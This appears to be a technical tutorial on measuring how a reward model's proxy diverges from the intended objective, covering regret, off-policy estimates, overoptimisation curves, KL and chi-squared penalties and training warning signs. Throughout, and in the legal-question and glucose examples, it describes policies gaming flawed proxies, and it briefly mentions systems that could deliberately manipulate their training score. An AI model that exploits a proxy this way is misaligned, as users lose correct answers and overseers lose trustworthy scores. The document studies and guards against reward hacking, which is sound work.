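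Some harm can occur before a policy reaches the proxy's maximum. The guarantees that Skalse and colleagues prove for STARC distances therefore concern the worst case over all changes of policy that do not lower the proxy score:

the largest J*(π) − J*(π′) over all π and π′ with J_proxy(π′) ≥ J_proxy(π).

For the altered proxy without answer E, the worst case is the loss of 0.57 points calculated earlier, although maximising that proxy gives D, the best answer, with a regret of 0. The worst case is the safer figure to use when training might stop at any point.

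An auditor can calculate regret on each of many prompts and average the results. Using regret avoids penalising a system for impossible tasks. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested agents in mazes, some of which had no solution. Every policy scores 0 in an unsolvable maze but has no regret, because no policy could have done better.

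### Training on the proxy and scoring the result

The most direct estimate comes from training a policy on the proxy and asking people to score its outputs. The result combines two quantities:

regret of the trained policy = regret of the proxy's best policy + value lost because training did not reach that policy.

The last term can be positive or negative, so failed training can make a good proxy look bad or a bad one look good. If training on a perfect proxy never moves the assistant from the reference policy, the measured regret is 3.5, and none of it comes from the proxy. If a run on the faulty proxy happens to stop when the assistant always gives D, the measured regret is 0, although the proxy's best policy has a regret of 16. Razin and colleagues found slow training with a perfectly accurate reward model, which shows that a good proxy can look bad in practice.

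One check is to record the proxy score as well. If it rose during training while the intended score fell, the proxy is probably the problem. If the proxy score barely moved, the training failed and the result provides little evidence about the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a similar comparison to identify a wrong learned objective. Their agents earned little intended reward in the test mazes but scored highly on an unintended goal, so they could pursue a goal but had learned the wrong one.

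Changing the training settings can also help explain a gap. Malik and colleagues found that reward models often failed to improve a policy of a different lineage. They repeated those runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and the gap remained, which makes a badly chosen penalty a less likely explanation.

Another option is to train a second policy on the intended objective with the same algorithm and use it as the comparison. Outside simulations this is rarely possible, since training needs far more scores than people can supply. The estimated regret can also be negative. In the bouncing-balls task of Wulfe and colleagues, it would be −2.4, because policies trained on a reward model did better than those trained on the true reward.

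The choice of optimiser can also change how reward models compare. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) tests reward models on 500 held-out prompts, with a larger reward model as the standard. A model trained with the usual Bradley–Terry loss and two alternative models performed similarly when they selected answers by best-of-n, but policies trained on the two alternatives with PPO quickly got worse. A good best-of-n result therefore doesn't show that a proxy is safe to train on. Best-of-n has no training step that could fail, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

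### Reweighting logged outputs

Running a new policy can be expensive or dangerous. Off-policy evaluation estimates its value from outputs that an older policy produced and people have already scored. The simplest version, called inverse propensity weighting or importance sampling, gives more weight to outputs that the new policy produces more often:

estimated value of π = average over logged answers of [π(y | x) / π_log(y | x)] × r*(x, y),

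where π_log is the policy that produced the log.

Suppose the log contains 1,000 answers from the reference policy, and the new policy always gives E. Answers A to D get a weight of 0, and E gets a weight of 1/0.001 = 1,000. About 37% of the time, the log contains no E, giving an estimate of 0. Another 37% of the time, it contains exactly one E, giving the correct value of −10. In the remaining cases, the estimate is −20 or lower. The estimate is correct on average, but its standard error is 10 points. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 100,000 scored answers, whereas someone who could run the new policy would need to score only one.

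A doubly robust estimate adds a cheap predictor of the intended score, such as a judge model. It averages the predictions over the new policy's outputs and then uses the log to correct them:

average prediction for the new policy's answers + average over logged answers of [weight × (intended score − prediction)].

The doubly robust estimator gives the right value on average if either the weights or the predictions are correct. A good predictor reduces the standard error because it leaves only small errors for the weights to correct. If the predicted score for E were −9, the standard error with 1,000 logged answers would fall from 10 points to 1. If the predictor were the faulty proxy, which gives E a score of 8, the standard error would rise to 18. If the log also contained no E, the estimate would be 8 for a policy whose true value is −10.

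Long outputs make the weights more extreme because an answer's weight is the product of the probability ratios for its words. If a new model makes each word of a 200-word answer 5% more likely than the old model did, the answer's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If it makes each word 5% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. As a result, most logged answers count for almost nothing and a few dominate the estimate.

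*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) replaces these ratios with weights based on meaning. The method represents each prompt and answer as a point in space, with similar texts close together, and weights the logged answers to cover the same regions as the new model's answers. It doesn't need word probabilities, which companies often keep private. The researchers tested it on existing human preferences for older models, using small language models as predictors. They measured value as the share of comparisons a model wins against a pool of opponents, and the table gives the average error in that share.

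| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.414 | 0.272 | 0.273 |
| Doubly robust | 0.088 | 0.065 | 0.125 |
| Predictions with an unweighted correction | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.139 |
| OTROPE | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.103 |
| A larger judge model alone | 0.153 | 0.228 | 0.159 |

A classifier supplied the ratios for the inverse propensity and doubly robust estimates, so some of their error may come from the classifier. Replacing learned representations with simple word counts reduced the GPT-4 error of the doubly robust method from 0.088 to 0.023, and that of OTROPE from 0.049 to 0.013.

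Even an error of 0.05 could reverse the order of two models with similar win rates. A more serious problem for audits is that OTROPE assumes similar answers have similar prediction errors. If answer E differs from a working program by a single line, the method could correct the prediction for E using the scores of programs that work.

### Searching for better alternatives

Regret also depends on the value of the best policy, which evaluators usually have to search for. If they find a policy that scores higher than the system's on the intended objective, the regret is at least the difference between the two scores. The regret could still be large even if they find nothing better.

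Suppose an assistant always gives answer C, so its regret is 2. An auditor who draws ten answers from the reference policy has about an 80% chance of finding D and estimating the regret correctly. Otherwise, the estimate is 0.

Noisy scores can make even the minimum estimate of regret too high, because the alternative with the highest rating is often one that the raters overrated. If 16 answers are equally good and the rating errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest rating will exceed the true score by about 1.8 points on average, and the auditor will report regret where there is none. Having new raters rescore the chosen alternative removes this bias.

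Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how much a poor search matters. They trained agents on mazes picked for high estimated regret. To estimate regret, they took the best attainable return to be either the highest return the agent had earned in that maze or the exact optimum, which a program can calculate for a small maze.

In one environment, agents used keys to open chests. Keys were scarce in most training mazes, so an agent could learn to treat collecting them as a goal in itself. In the test mazes, keys were plentiful and chests were scarce, so collecting every key wasted time. Agents rarely earned a high return in these mazes by chance, so their best past return was low, and the regret estimated from it was small in the mazes that exposed the wrong goal. With this estimate, the more flexible of the two maze-picking methods did worse than ordinary training on random mazes. The same method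 was highly robust in all three environments when it used the exact optimum, even if only one maze in 100,000 exposed the wrong goal. An auditor who searches only among a model's own outputs risks the same bias, which is a reason to include answers from experts and other models.

### Low test error and high regret

Comparing a proxy's scores with human labels is much easier than estimating regret, but low test error does not always imply low regret. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low expected test error guarantees low worst-case regret. However, they also prove that for any fixed test error, there are realistic data distributions that allow the reward model to produce a policy with high regret, which they call an error-regret mismatch.

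The one-step case shows how both statements can be true. Let ε be the proxy's average absolute error on the test distribution, and let p be the probability of the rarest answer in that distribution. The answer with the highest proxy score can be worse than the best answer only if the proxy overrates the former, underrates the latter, or both. So the regret is at most the sum of the errors on those two answers. Each error counts towards ε in proportion to the answer's probability, which is at least p, so

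regret ≤ ε / p.

In the coding example ε is 0.018 and p is 0.001, so the bound is 18, close to the actual regret of 16. To guarantee a regret below 1, the test error would have to be below 0.001. But no single positive error target guarantees low regret for all test data. For any positive ε, if answer E is so rare that 18 times its probability is less than ε, the proxy meets the error target and the regret is still 16. The test error needed to guarantee low regret therefore depends on how rare the worst mistakes are in the test data.

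Test error also treats all mistakes alike, while regret depends mostly on overestimates. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that reduces to

regret ≤ (highest intended value − highest proxy score) + largest overestimate.

For the faulty proxy, this gives (6 − 8) + 18 = 16, which is exactly the true regret. If the proxy also scored answer A at −100, the average test error would rise from 0.018 to about 30, but the regret would not change, because nobody who maximises the proxy would choose A.

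How often a mismatch happens in practice is a separate question. Buckman and colleagues argue that results near the worst case are likely when a system learns from a fixed dataset. Bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and the data contain little information about most of them, so some bad policies will look excellent by mistake, and optimisation will select one. However, most of the decent reward models that Malik and colleagues tested improved the policies trained on them, in training runs that also penalised moving away from the reference policy.

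Such a penalty doesn't remove the problem, and Fluri and colleagues show that similar mismatches persist with regularisation of this kind. The usual penalty is λ times the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the new policy's answers. The policy that maximises the proxy value minus this penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

reference probability × e^(proxy score/λ).

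With λ = 1, the assistant gives E 4% of the time and its intended value is 4.9, well above the reference policy's 2.5. With λ = 0.5, it gives E 26% of the time and its intended value falls to 1.8. The test error is 0.018 in both cases, so it can't show which penalty is strong enough.

A good test score does support conclusions about policies that stay close to the test data. If a policy makes no answer more than K times as likely as it is in the test distribution, its average error is at most K times the test error. For best-of-16 on the reference policy's answers, K is at most 16. In the coding example, this policy's average proxy score is 5.88 and its average error is at most 16 × 0.018 = 0.29, so its average intended value is at least 5.59.

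The auditor also has to allow for mistakes that didn't appear in the test sample. If none of 3,000 random answers is seriously overestimated, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 answers in the test distribution are. Best-of-16 would then return a seriously overestimated answer less than 1.6% of the time. Serious mistakes could still be common in situations that the test data leave out, and the lay summary of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* describes training examples as "unsafe" when they don't cover important scenarios.

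### Regret under uncertain objectives

The evidence about what stakeholders want may fit several objectives. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two different reward functions can have the same optimal policy, so even watching someone act perfectly may not show which one they are pursuing. When several objectives are plausible, an auditor can calculate a policy's regret under each and report the average or the maximum.

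An early way to obtain such a set comes from Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, who treat the proxy as evidence about the intended objective instead of a definition of it. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a given proxy if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(proxy | intended objective) ∝ exp(β × average intended value of the behaviour the proxy produces in training),

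where β is larger for a more competent designer. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible intended objective.

Inverse Reward Design gives the example of a robot that has to reach a target and whose designer prefers that it cross dirt instead of grass. The designer never thought about lava, so the proxy has no penalty for it. A reward function that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour in the lava-free training environment, so the proxy is no evidence that lava is harmless. When lava appears, the regret of driving through it is zero under some plausible objectives and large under others, so a cautious planner goes around it. The calculation works only if the set of candidates includes an objective close to the intended one and the designer chose the proxy with that training environment in mind.

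Averaging over plausible objectives can hide such a risk. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) points out that maximising the average reward over these objectives is the same as planning with their mean, which ignores the uncertainty. Minimising average regret is also equivalent, because the best attainable value under each objective doesn't depend on the policy chosen.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that E is worth its proxy score of 8 and a 10% chance that it is worth −10. Always giving E has an average regret of 0.1 × 16 = 1.6, while always giving D has an average regret of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. E therefore has the lower average regret, but its maximum regret is 16, compared with 2 for D.

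Maximum regret is also different from worst-case value. Suppose answer X is worth 10 under one objective and −1 under another, while answer Y is worth 1 under the first and 0 under the second. Y has the better worst-case value, but its maximum regret is 9 points, compared with 1 for X.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply maximum regret to language model training. In the version they implement, an objective is plausible if its scores for the answers to a prompt differ from the proxy's by no more than a total of δ. The maximum regret of a policy that gives answer i with probability πᵢ is then

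δ + the largest value of (proxy score of i − δπᵢ) − the policy's average proxy score.

In the coding example, the intended scores are just inside the plausible set when δ is 18, because the proxy overrates E by 18 and scores every other answer correctly. The formula then gives 18 + 6 − 8 = 16 for always giving E, which matches the true regret. The policy with the lowest maximum regret, 12.4, gives E 42% of the time, D 31%, C 19% and B 8%. Its true regret is 7.4, less than half that of always giving E but about twice that of the reference policy. The plausible set doesn't identify which answer the proxy overrates, so the policy hedges against errors in every answer's score and still gives E most often.

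Wang, Liu and Blanchet trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on a small reward model and scored it with another. For each method, they reported the largest improvement over the initial policy at any point in training.

| Training method | Peak improvement |
|---|---|
| Maximum regret, full version | 1.43 |
| GRPO (compares answers within a group) | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Maximum regret, simpler version | 1.17 |
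| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

The full version widened the plausible set as the policy moved away from its starting point, and it spread the correction over several answers. The simpler version did slightly worse than ordinary training, so the gain came from these refinements as much as from the use of regret. The comparison probably also overstates the method's advantage. The experiments used a stronger reward model to calibrate the plausible set and tune other settings, and a developer without a trusted evaluator would not know when each method had peaked.

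The paper also proves that when the proxy ranks all answers correctly, minimising maximum regret preserves at least as much intended value as maximising worst-case value. In that case, however, maximising the proxy would already give the best answer.

### When nobody knows the best policy

Nobody can calculate the best possible essay or the best redesign of a large piece of software the way a program can calculate the best route through a maze. Researchers working on open-ended tasks therefore measure regret against something they can observe, and the meaning of the result depends on what they choose.

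The most common baseline is the policy before training, which Wang, Liu and Blanchet use. Malik and colleagues also compare their results with a model trained directly on the same kind of preference data. This is a harder test, because it shows whether using a reward model improved on direct training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues train agents only on mazes that expose the wrong goal, and treat their performance as a practical upper limit for such mazes. Expert answers can provide a similar standard, but the estimated regret becomes negative once a system outperforms the experts, and then it doesn't show how much better the system could have been.

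Comparing a system with a pool of opponents avoids the need for a best policy, but win rates, like rank measures, ignore the size of each loss. Comparing it with no deployment, the baseline Marklund and colleagues prefer, can reveal serious harm that a comparison between two bad systems would miss.

Normalised regret is even harder to use, because calculating it requires the value of the worst attainable policy as well as the best. If the coding assistant could also give an answer F that deleted the user's files and was worth −1,000, the normalised regret of always giving E would fall from 1 to 0.016, even though the user would still lose 16 points. For an open-ended task, reporting the loss in intended value against a named baseline is more informative, and normalised regret is better kept for tasks where the best and worst attainable values are known.

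## How the gap changes as the proxy is optimised harder

An overoptimisation curve can show whether less training on the proxy would have given a better result. A regret figure can't, because it describes only one policy. To produce the curve, researchers raise the optimisation pressure in steps and record the average proxy and intended scores at each step. Typically, both scores rise at first, and then the intended score falls while the proxy score keeps rising. This is a quantitative form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

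### A best-of-n curve for the coding example

Best-of-n sampling gives the simplest curve, because n alone sets the pressure and nobody has to train anything. Let F be the probability that one draw from the reference policy scores no higher on the proxy than a given answer. All n draws do so with probability Fⁿ. As Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, best-of-n therefore returns that answer with probability

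Fⁿ − (F of the answer ranked just below it)ⁿ.

This probability is 1 − 0.999ⁿ for answer E and 0.999ⁿ − 0.85ⁿ for answer D. Weighting the scores by these probabilities gives the curve. The last two columns show the distance from the reference policy.

| n | Probability of E | Mean proxy score | Mean intended score | KL divergence | log n − (n−1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2.50 | 2.48 | 0 | 0 |
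| 16 | 1.6% | 5.88 | 5.60 | 1.60 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 6.12 | 5.01 | 1.98 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 7.26 | −4.12 | 4.41 | 5.91 |

The intended score peaks at 5.61 when n is 19, and from n = 249 the assistant does worse than the reference policy. The early gains come from replacing A, B and C with D. By n = 64 those three answers have almost disappeared, so nearly all further gains on the proxy come from E. The proxy score rises throughout, so nobody could detect the change from that score alone.

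### Distance from the reference policy

Training has no equivalent of the n in best-of-n, so curves for trained policies usually show the KL divergence from the reference policy on the horizontal axis. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For best-of-n, researchers usually take the divergence to be log n − (n−1)/n, but Beirami and colleagues prove that this is only an upper bound. The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to include the same answer twice. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n−1)δ, which is negligible for long answers and moderate n.

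The coding example has only five answers, and the formula is 1.5 nats too high at n = 1,000. The formula also grows without limit, while the true divergence can't exceed log 1,000 (6.91 nats), its value for a policy that always gives E. For a question with two equally likely answers, the limit is 0.69 nats.

Even when the KL divergence is known exactly, it doesn't determine a policy's average intended score. In the coding example, best-of-9 has a divergence of 1.20 and an average intended score of 5.37. The policy that maximises the proxy with a KL penalty of λ = 1 has almost the same divergence, 1.22, but averages only 4.92 because it gives E about four times as often. KL divergence therefore works well as an axis for comparing proxies under one optimisation method, but poorly for comparing methods.

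### The fitted curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Drawing a full curve requires far more scores against the intended objective than people can affordably supply. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised language models against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

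The best-of-n results come from one large pool of N answers to each prompt, averaged over every possible subset of n answers. The answer that the proxy ranks k-th from the bottom of the pool ranks highest in a share C(k−1, n−1)/C(N, n) of the subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One pool per prompt therefore gives the whole curve up to n = N.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the change in gold score:

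best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how fast it erodes. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results of a new experiment that went up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

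Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell less under heavy optimisation. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

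The formula also predicts the benefit of fresh labels. If developers retrain the reward model k times at equal distances, the final gold score rises by βd log k, provided α and β stay the same and the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction. Their gold model is itself only a better proxy, and they thought the formulas might fail for systems that can deliberately manipulate the score they are trained on.

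Besides rising and then falling, the true score can improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then recover, according to work by Khalaf and colleagues that Wahi cites. In Wahi's own calculation with five possible outputs, the shape depends on which outputs the proxy overrates. When it overrates two rare, poor outputs, the true score under best-of-n rises from 0.31 to 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10 as n increases. When the output it overrates most is the most common one, which is worthless, the true score falls from the start.

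### How much pressure the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one for a simplified setting in which the intended scores of possible answers follow a normal distribution. The gain over the reference policy is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

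where σ is the standard deviation of the intended scores, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The limit from K exists because very good answers are rare under the reference policy, so a policy that gives them often must diverge far from it. The limit from M exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data can't identify anything better than the best relevant answer among them. Past roughly K = log(pM), optimising further brings no more gain. More data raises the limit from M slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by only 37%.

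The researchers tested how the peak gold score depends on M, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. Returns to data clearly diminish fast, but these results barely distinguish the predicted √(log M) from log M. Results from the larger proxies supported the prediction more clearly when the labels had no noise.

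The rule shows how the KL limit should grow with the data, but not when to stop a particular run. Nobody knows p for a real task, and Aouad and colleagues found each peak from the gold scores. They also reweighted sampled answers instead of training policies. Their theory doesn't explain why the intended score falls. Its proxy is the best possible estimate given the data, and optimising such a proxy never lowers the expected intended value.

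### Why the intended score turns down

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measure how far intended value falls, on a scale where the worst policy has 0 and the best has 1. The normalised drop height is the highest value reached during optimisation minus the value at full pressure. For best-of-n in the coding example, the drop height is (5.61 + 10)/16, or 0.98.

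One study tested whether the true reward drops as a proxy is optimised harder. It used small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated ones, and found drops in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This percentage can't be carried over to real systems, because each proxy was a blend of the true reward and a random one.

Their explanation is geometric, and a case with three answers illustrates it. Suppose X, Y and Z have intended scores of 0, 3 and 2 and proxy scores of 0, 2 and 3. The answers start with equal probabilities, which then change in whichever direction raises the average proxy score fastest. X becomes less likely and the other two more likely, so the average intended score also rises, from 1.67 to 2.40. At that point X has a probability of 0, Y has 0.4 and Z has 0.6. The average proxy score can now rise only if probability moves from Y to Z, which lowers the average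 intended score to 2 once Z has all the probability.

In longer tasks, the visit counts of all possible policies form a shape with flat faces. Optimisation moves in a straight line until it reaches a face, then turns to follow it. The new direction still improves the proxy but may reduce intended value. A loss of intended value is less likely when the angle between the proxy and intended reward directions is smaller.

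Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. If the angle is at most θ, training should stop when

proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × the proxy gain per unit in its steepest direction,

with distance measured in visit counts. In the example with three answers, the angle is 38° and the steepest gain is 2.16, so the threshold is 1.34. Moving from Y to Z gains only 0.71 per unit, so the rule stops training at the turn, exactly at the peak. But the rule is cautious. If the proxy had been perfect and the developer had still allowed for 38°, training would have stopped at the same place and lost 0.4 of the 3 points available.

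In the experiments, the stopping rule prevented every drop but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It also gives no protection if the true angle is larger than θ. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance for general-purpose AI, and that developers therefore need a principled limit on optimisation. The stopping rule is consistent with this argument because it needs a bound on the angle, which nobody has for a frontier model. They also suggest that severe failure is plausibly the default, which is harder to assess. Four-fifths of the simulated cases showed no drop, but the environments were tiny.

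### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues start from something easier to estimate than an angle, the correlation r between the proxy and the intended score under the reference policy. They prove that

intended gain/σ* ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)],

where the gains are relative to the reference policy, and σ* and σ_proxy are the standard deviations of the two scores under it. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the new probability divided by the reference probability, minus 1. For tasks with many steps, visit counts replace the probabilities.

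KL divergence uses the logarithm of the same ratio, so it penalises rare outputs much less. A bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) implies that χ² for best-of-n is at most (n−1)²/(2n−1), or about n/2, while KL divergence grows no faster than log n.

The correlation in the coding example is 0.96, and the theorem works well there:

| n | Guaranteed change in intended score | Actual change |
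|---|---|---|
| 16 | at least +2.27 | +3.11 |
| 64 | at least +2.07 | +2.52 |
| 1,000 | at least −6.75 | −6.60 |

The guarantee is highest at about n = 23, close to the true peak at 19. Calculating it requires no intended scores for the optimised outputs, but it does require estimates of r and the spread of the intended scores from labelled outputs of the reference policy. If those labelled outputs happened to include no E, the estimated correlation would be exactly 1, the penalty would vanish, and more optimisation would always appear better under the formula.

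The researchers tested penalties based on this idea in five tasks. The table shows each method's median true reward over five runs, using its best penalty strength. Higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visit counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
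| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, optimisation made every policy worse than its reference policy. In the glucose task, the proxy favours cheaper treatment. A policy can give slightly less insulin at each step, which barely changes its action probabilities but takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visit counts detects this, but a penalty on actions mostly doesn't.

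The two kinds of penalty are the same for a language model that gives a single answer. In that setting, the advantage of χ² over KL was smaller than the variation between KL runs. The comparison also used the true reward to choose the best penalty strengths, although χ² penalties tended to work over a wider range of strengths.

### The tails of the proxy's error

A proxy score is the intended score plus an error. If the two are independent and normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy score brings, on average,

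variance of intended score / (variance of intended score + variance of error)

points of intended score. With equal variances, half of every gain is real. The intended score never falls in this case, so the falls in their experiments must have another cause. They mainly blame outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the effect of optimising a proxy depends heavily on how likely extreme errors are. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If this probability is 1/x² for x above 1, a policy that produces errors above 10,000 once in every 2,000 answers gains 10 points of average proxy score with a KL divergence of only 0.005 nats. The same gain requires at least 7.6 nats if the errors follow an exponential distribution with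 a mean of 1, and at least 50 nats if they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

When the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty hardly restrains a policy that exploits them. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies can reach any proxy score while barely diverging from the reference policy and doing no better than it on the intended objective. They prove a similar result for keeping only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a cut-off. If the error is independent of the intended score and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the cut-off eventually selects only for error, and the average intended score returns to what it was without selection.

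The opposite happens when errors are light-tailed and independent of the intended score. Enough optimisation can then raise the intended score to any level, provided it has no upper limit. The intended score can end below its starting level only if large errors go with low intended scores, as they do for answer E. The researchers acknowledge that independence probably fails in practice.

Tests of two open reward models suggest that their errors are light-tailed. One of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, gave approximately normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a chat model, although its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings also found little: using the best one 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03 points. However, 16,000 texts give little information about errors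 rarer than one in 16,000. Even if the errors are light-tailed, they may not be independent of quality.

### Warning signs during training

Developers want a warning before the peak, or soon after it. Two papers from 2026 propose measures that compare the proxy with an independent score of the system's current outputs, such as expert ratings or answers to questions with known solutions. In the coding example, two of these measures change as follows:

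| n | Mean intended score | Signed proxy gap | Correlation among current outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.48 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 4.62 | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 5.60 | 0.29 | −0.21 |
| 64 | 5.01 | 1.12 | −1.00 |

Wahi defines the signed proxy gap as the policy's average proxy score minus its average intended score. Like other simple differences, it depends on the proxy's units. If test results were scored out of 100, a real improvement would count ten times as much on the proxy, and the gap would rise from 22.5 at n = 1 to 53.2 at n = 16. Reporting only the change since the start of training removes a constant offset, but the result still depends on the proxy's units.

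Even on a common scale, the gap widens while the assistant is still improving, and no particular gap size marks the point where its performance peaks. Wahi also bounds the change in the gap by the range of possible errors multiplied by √(KL/2). At n = 16, this bound is 16 points, but the actual change is 0.27.

Correlation doesn't require the two scores to share a scale. For a policy that maximises the proxy with a KL penalty, its sign shows whether optimising slightly harder would raise or lower the average intended score. A slight weakening of the penalty changes each answer's probability in proportion to the update that policy gradient training would give it, so the average intended score changes in proportion to the covariance between the two scores among the current outputs. Best-of-n doesn't follow this rule exactly, but in the example its correlation turns negative at n = 13, before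 the peak at n = 19. A sample of outputs can still miss the negative correlation. At n = 16, about one in eight samples of 128 outputs would contain no E and show a correlation of 1.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) calculated a rolling correlation of this kind for an 8-billion-parameter language model they trained to answer yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, and ignored correctness. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, almost entirely because the model stopped giving an answer in the required form. Its responses had grown to fill the 256-token limit, so the final answer line may have been cut off.

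The rolling correlation stayed near zero throughout the run, correctly showing that higher proxy scores were not producing better answers. Each window covered 128 scored responses, or about four of the 476 training steps, so the measure could in principle have revealed this almost immediately, but Sahoo and Shenk calculated it only after training. They also pooled responses to different questions, so differences between questions could affect the correlation.

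Their other measure, the regret gap, is not regret in the usual sense. It is

rise in proxy score − α × rise in true score,

where α is the slope of the proxy score against the true score during the first 10% of training. This puts the scores on a common scale, but it assumes that they move together during that warm-up. If they are already moving in opposite directions, α is negative, and a later fall in the true score makes the gap smaller.

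The legal experiment did not satisfy this assumption. On 84 held-out questions, accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, before the warm-up had ended. The true score also hid most of the damage because it gave 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Its average on the 320 test questions fell only from 0.10 to 0.035 while accuracy fell sharply. The final regret gap of 1.1 therefore mostly reflects the rise in the proxy. Checking accuracy on the held-out questions every 15 steps would have given a clearer and earlier warning than the regret gap could.

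## Counterfactual comparison

An overoptimisation curve can show that a proxy has started to do harm, but not which fault in the proxy is responsible. Sahoo and Shenk's legal proxy rewarded citations, jargon and length together, so any of them could have caused the fall in accuracy. Counterfactual comparison changes one thing, holds the rest fixed, and measures the effect on outputs or scores. Researchers have varied the objective used to rank a set of candidates, single features of an output, and a model's beliefs about what earns reward.

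### Swapping the objective

An objective swap starts with a fixed set of candidates. The auditor selects from it once by the proxy and once by a better measure of the intended objective, and compares the selections using two numbers:

overlap = number of candidates in both selections ÷ number in each selection

value lost = average intended score of the intended objective's selection − average intended score of the proxy's selection

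Suppose a developer keeps the best two of the five answers in the coding example. The top two by the proxy are E and D, and the top two by the intended score are D and C, so the overlap is one half. E and D have an average intended score of −2, while D and C average 5, so the loss is 7 points. If E's intended score were 3.9 instead of −10, the loss would be only 0.05, but the overlap would still be one half because it measures only how many answers the two selections share.

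*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The care was for people with complex health needs, but the score predicted patients' medical costs. The researchers had the scores, costs and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one hospital.

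The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so an auditor who checked it only against costs would have found almost nothing wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because of barriers to getting care. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8.

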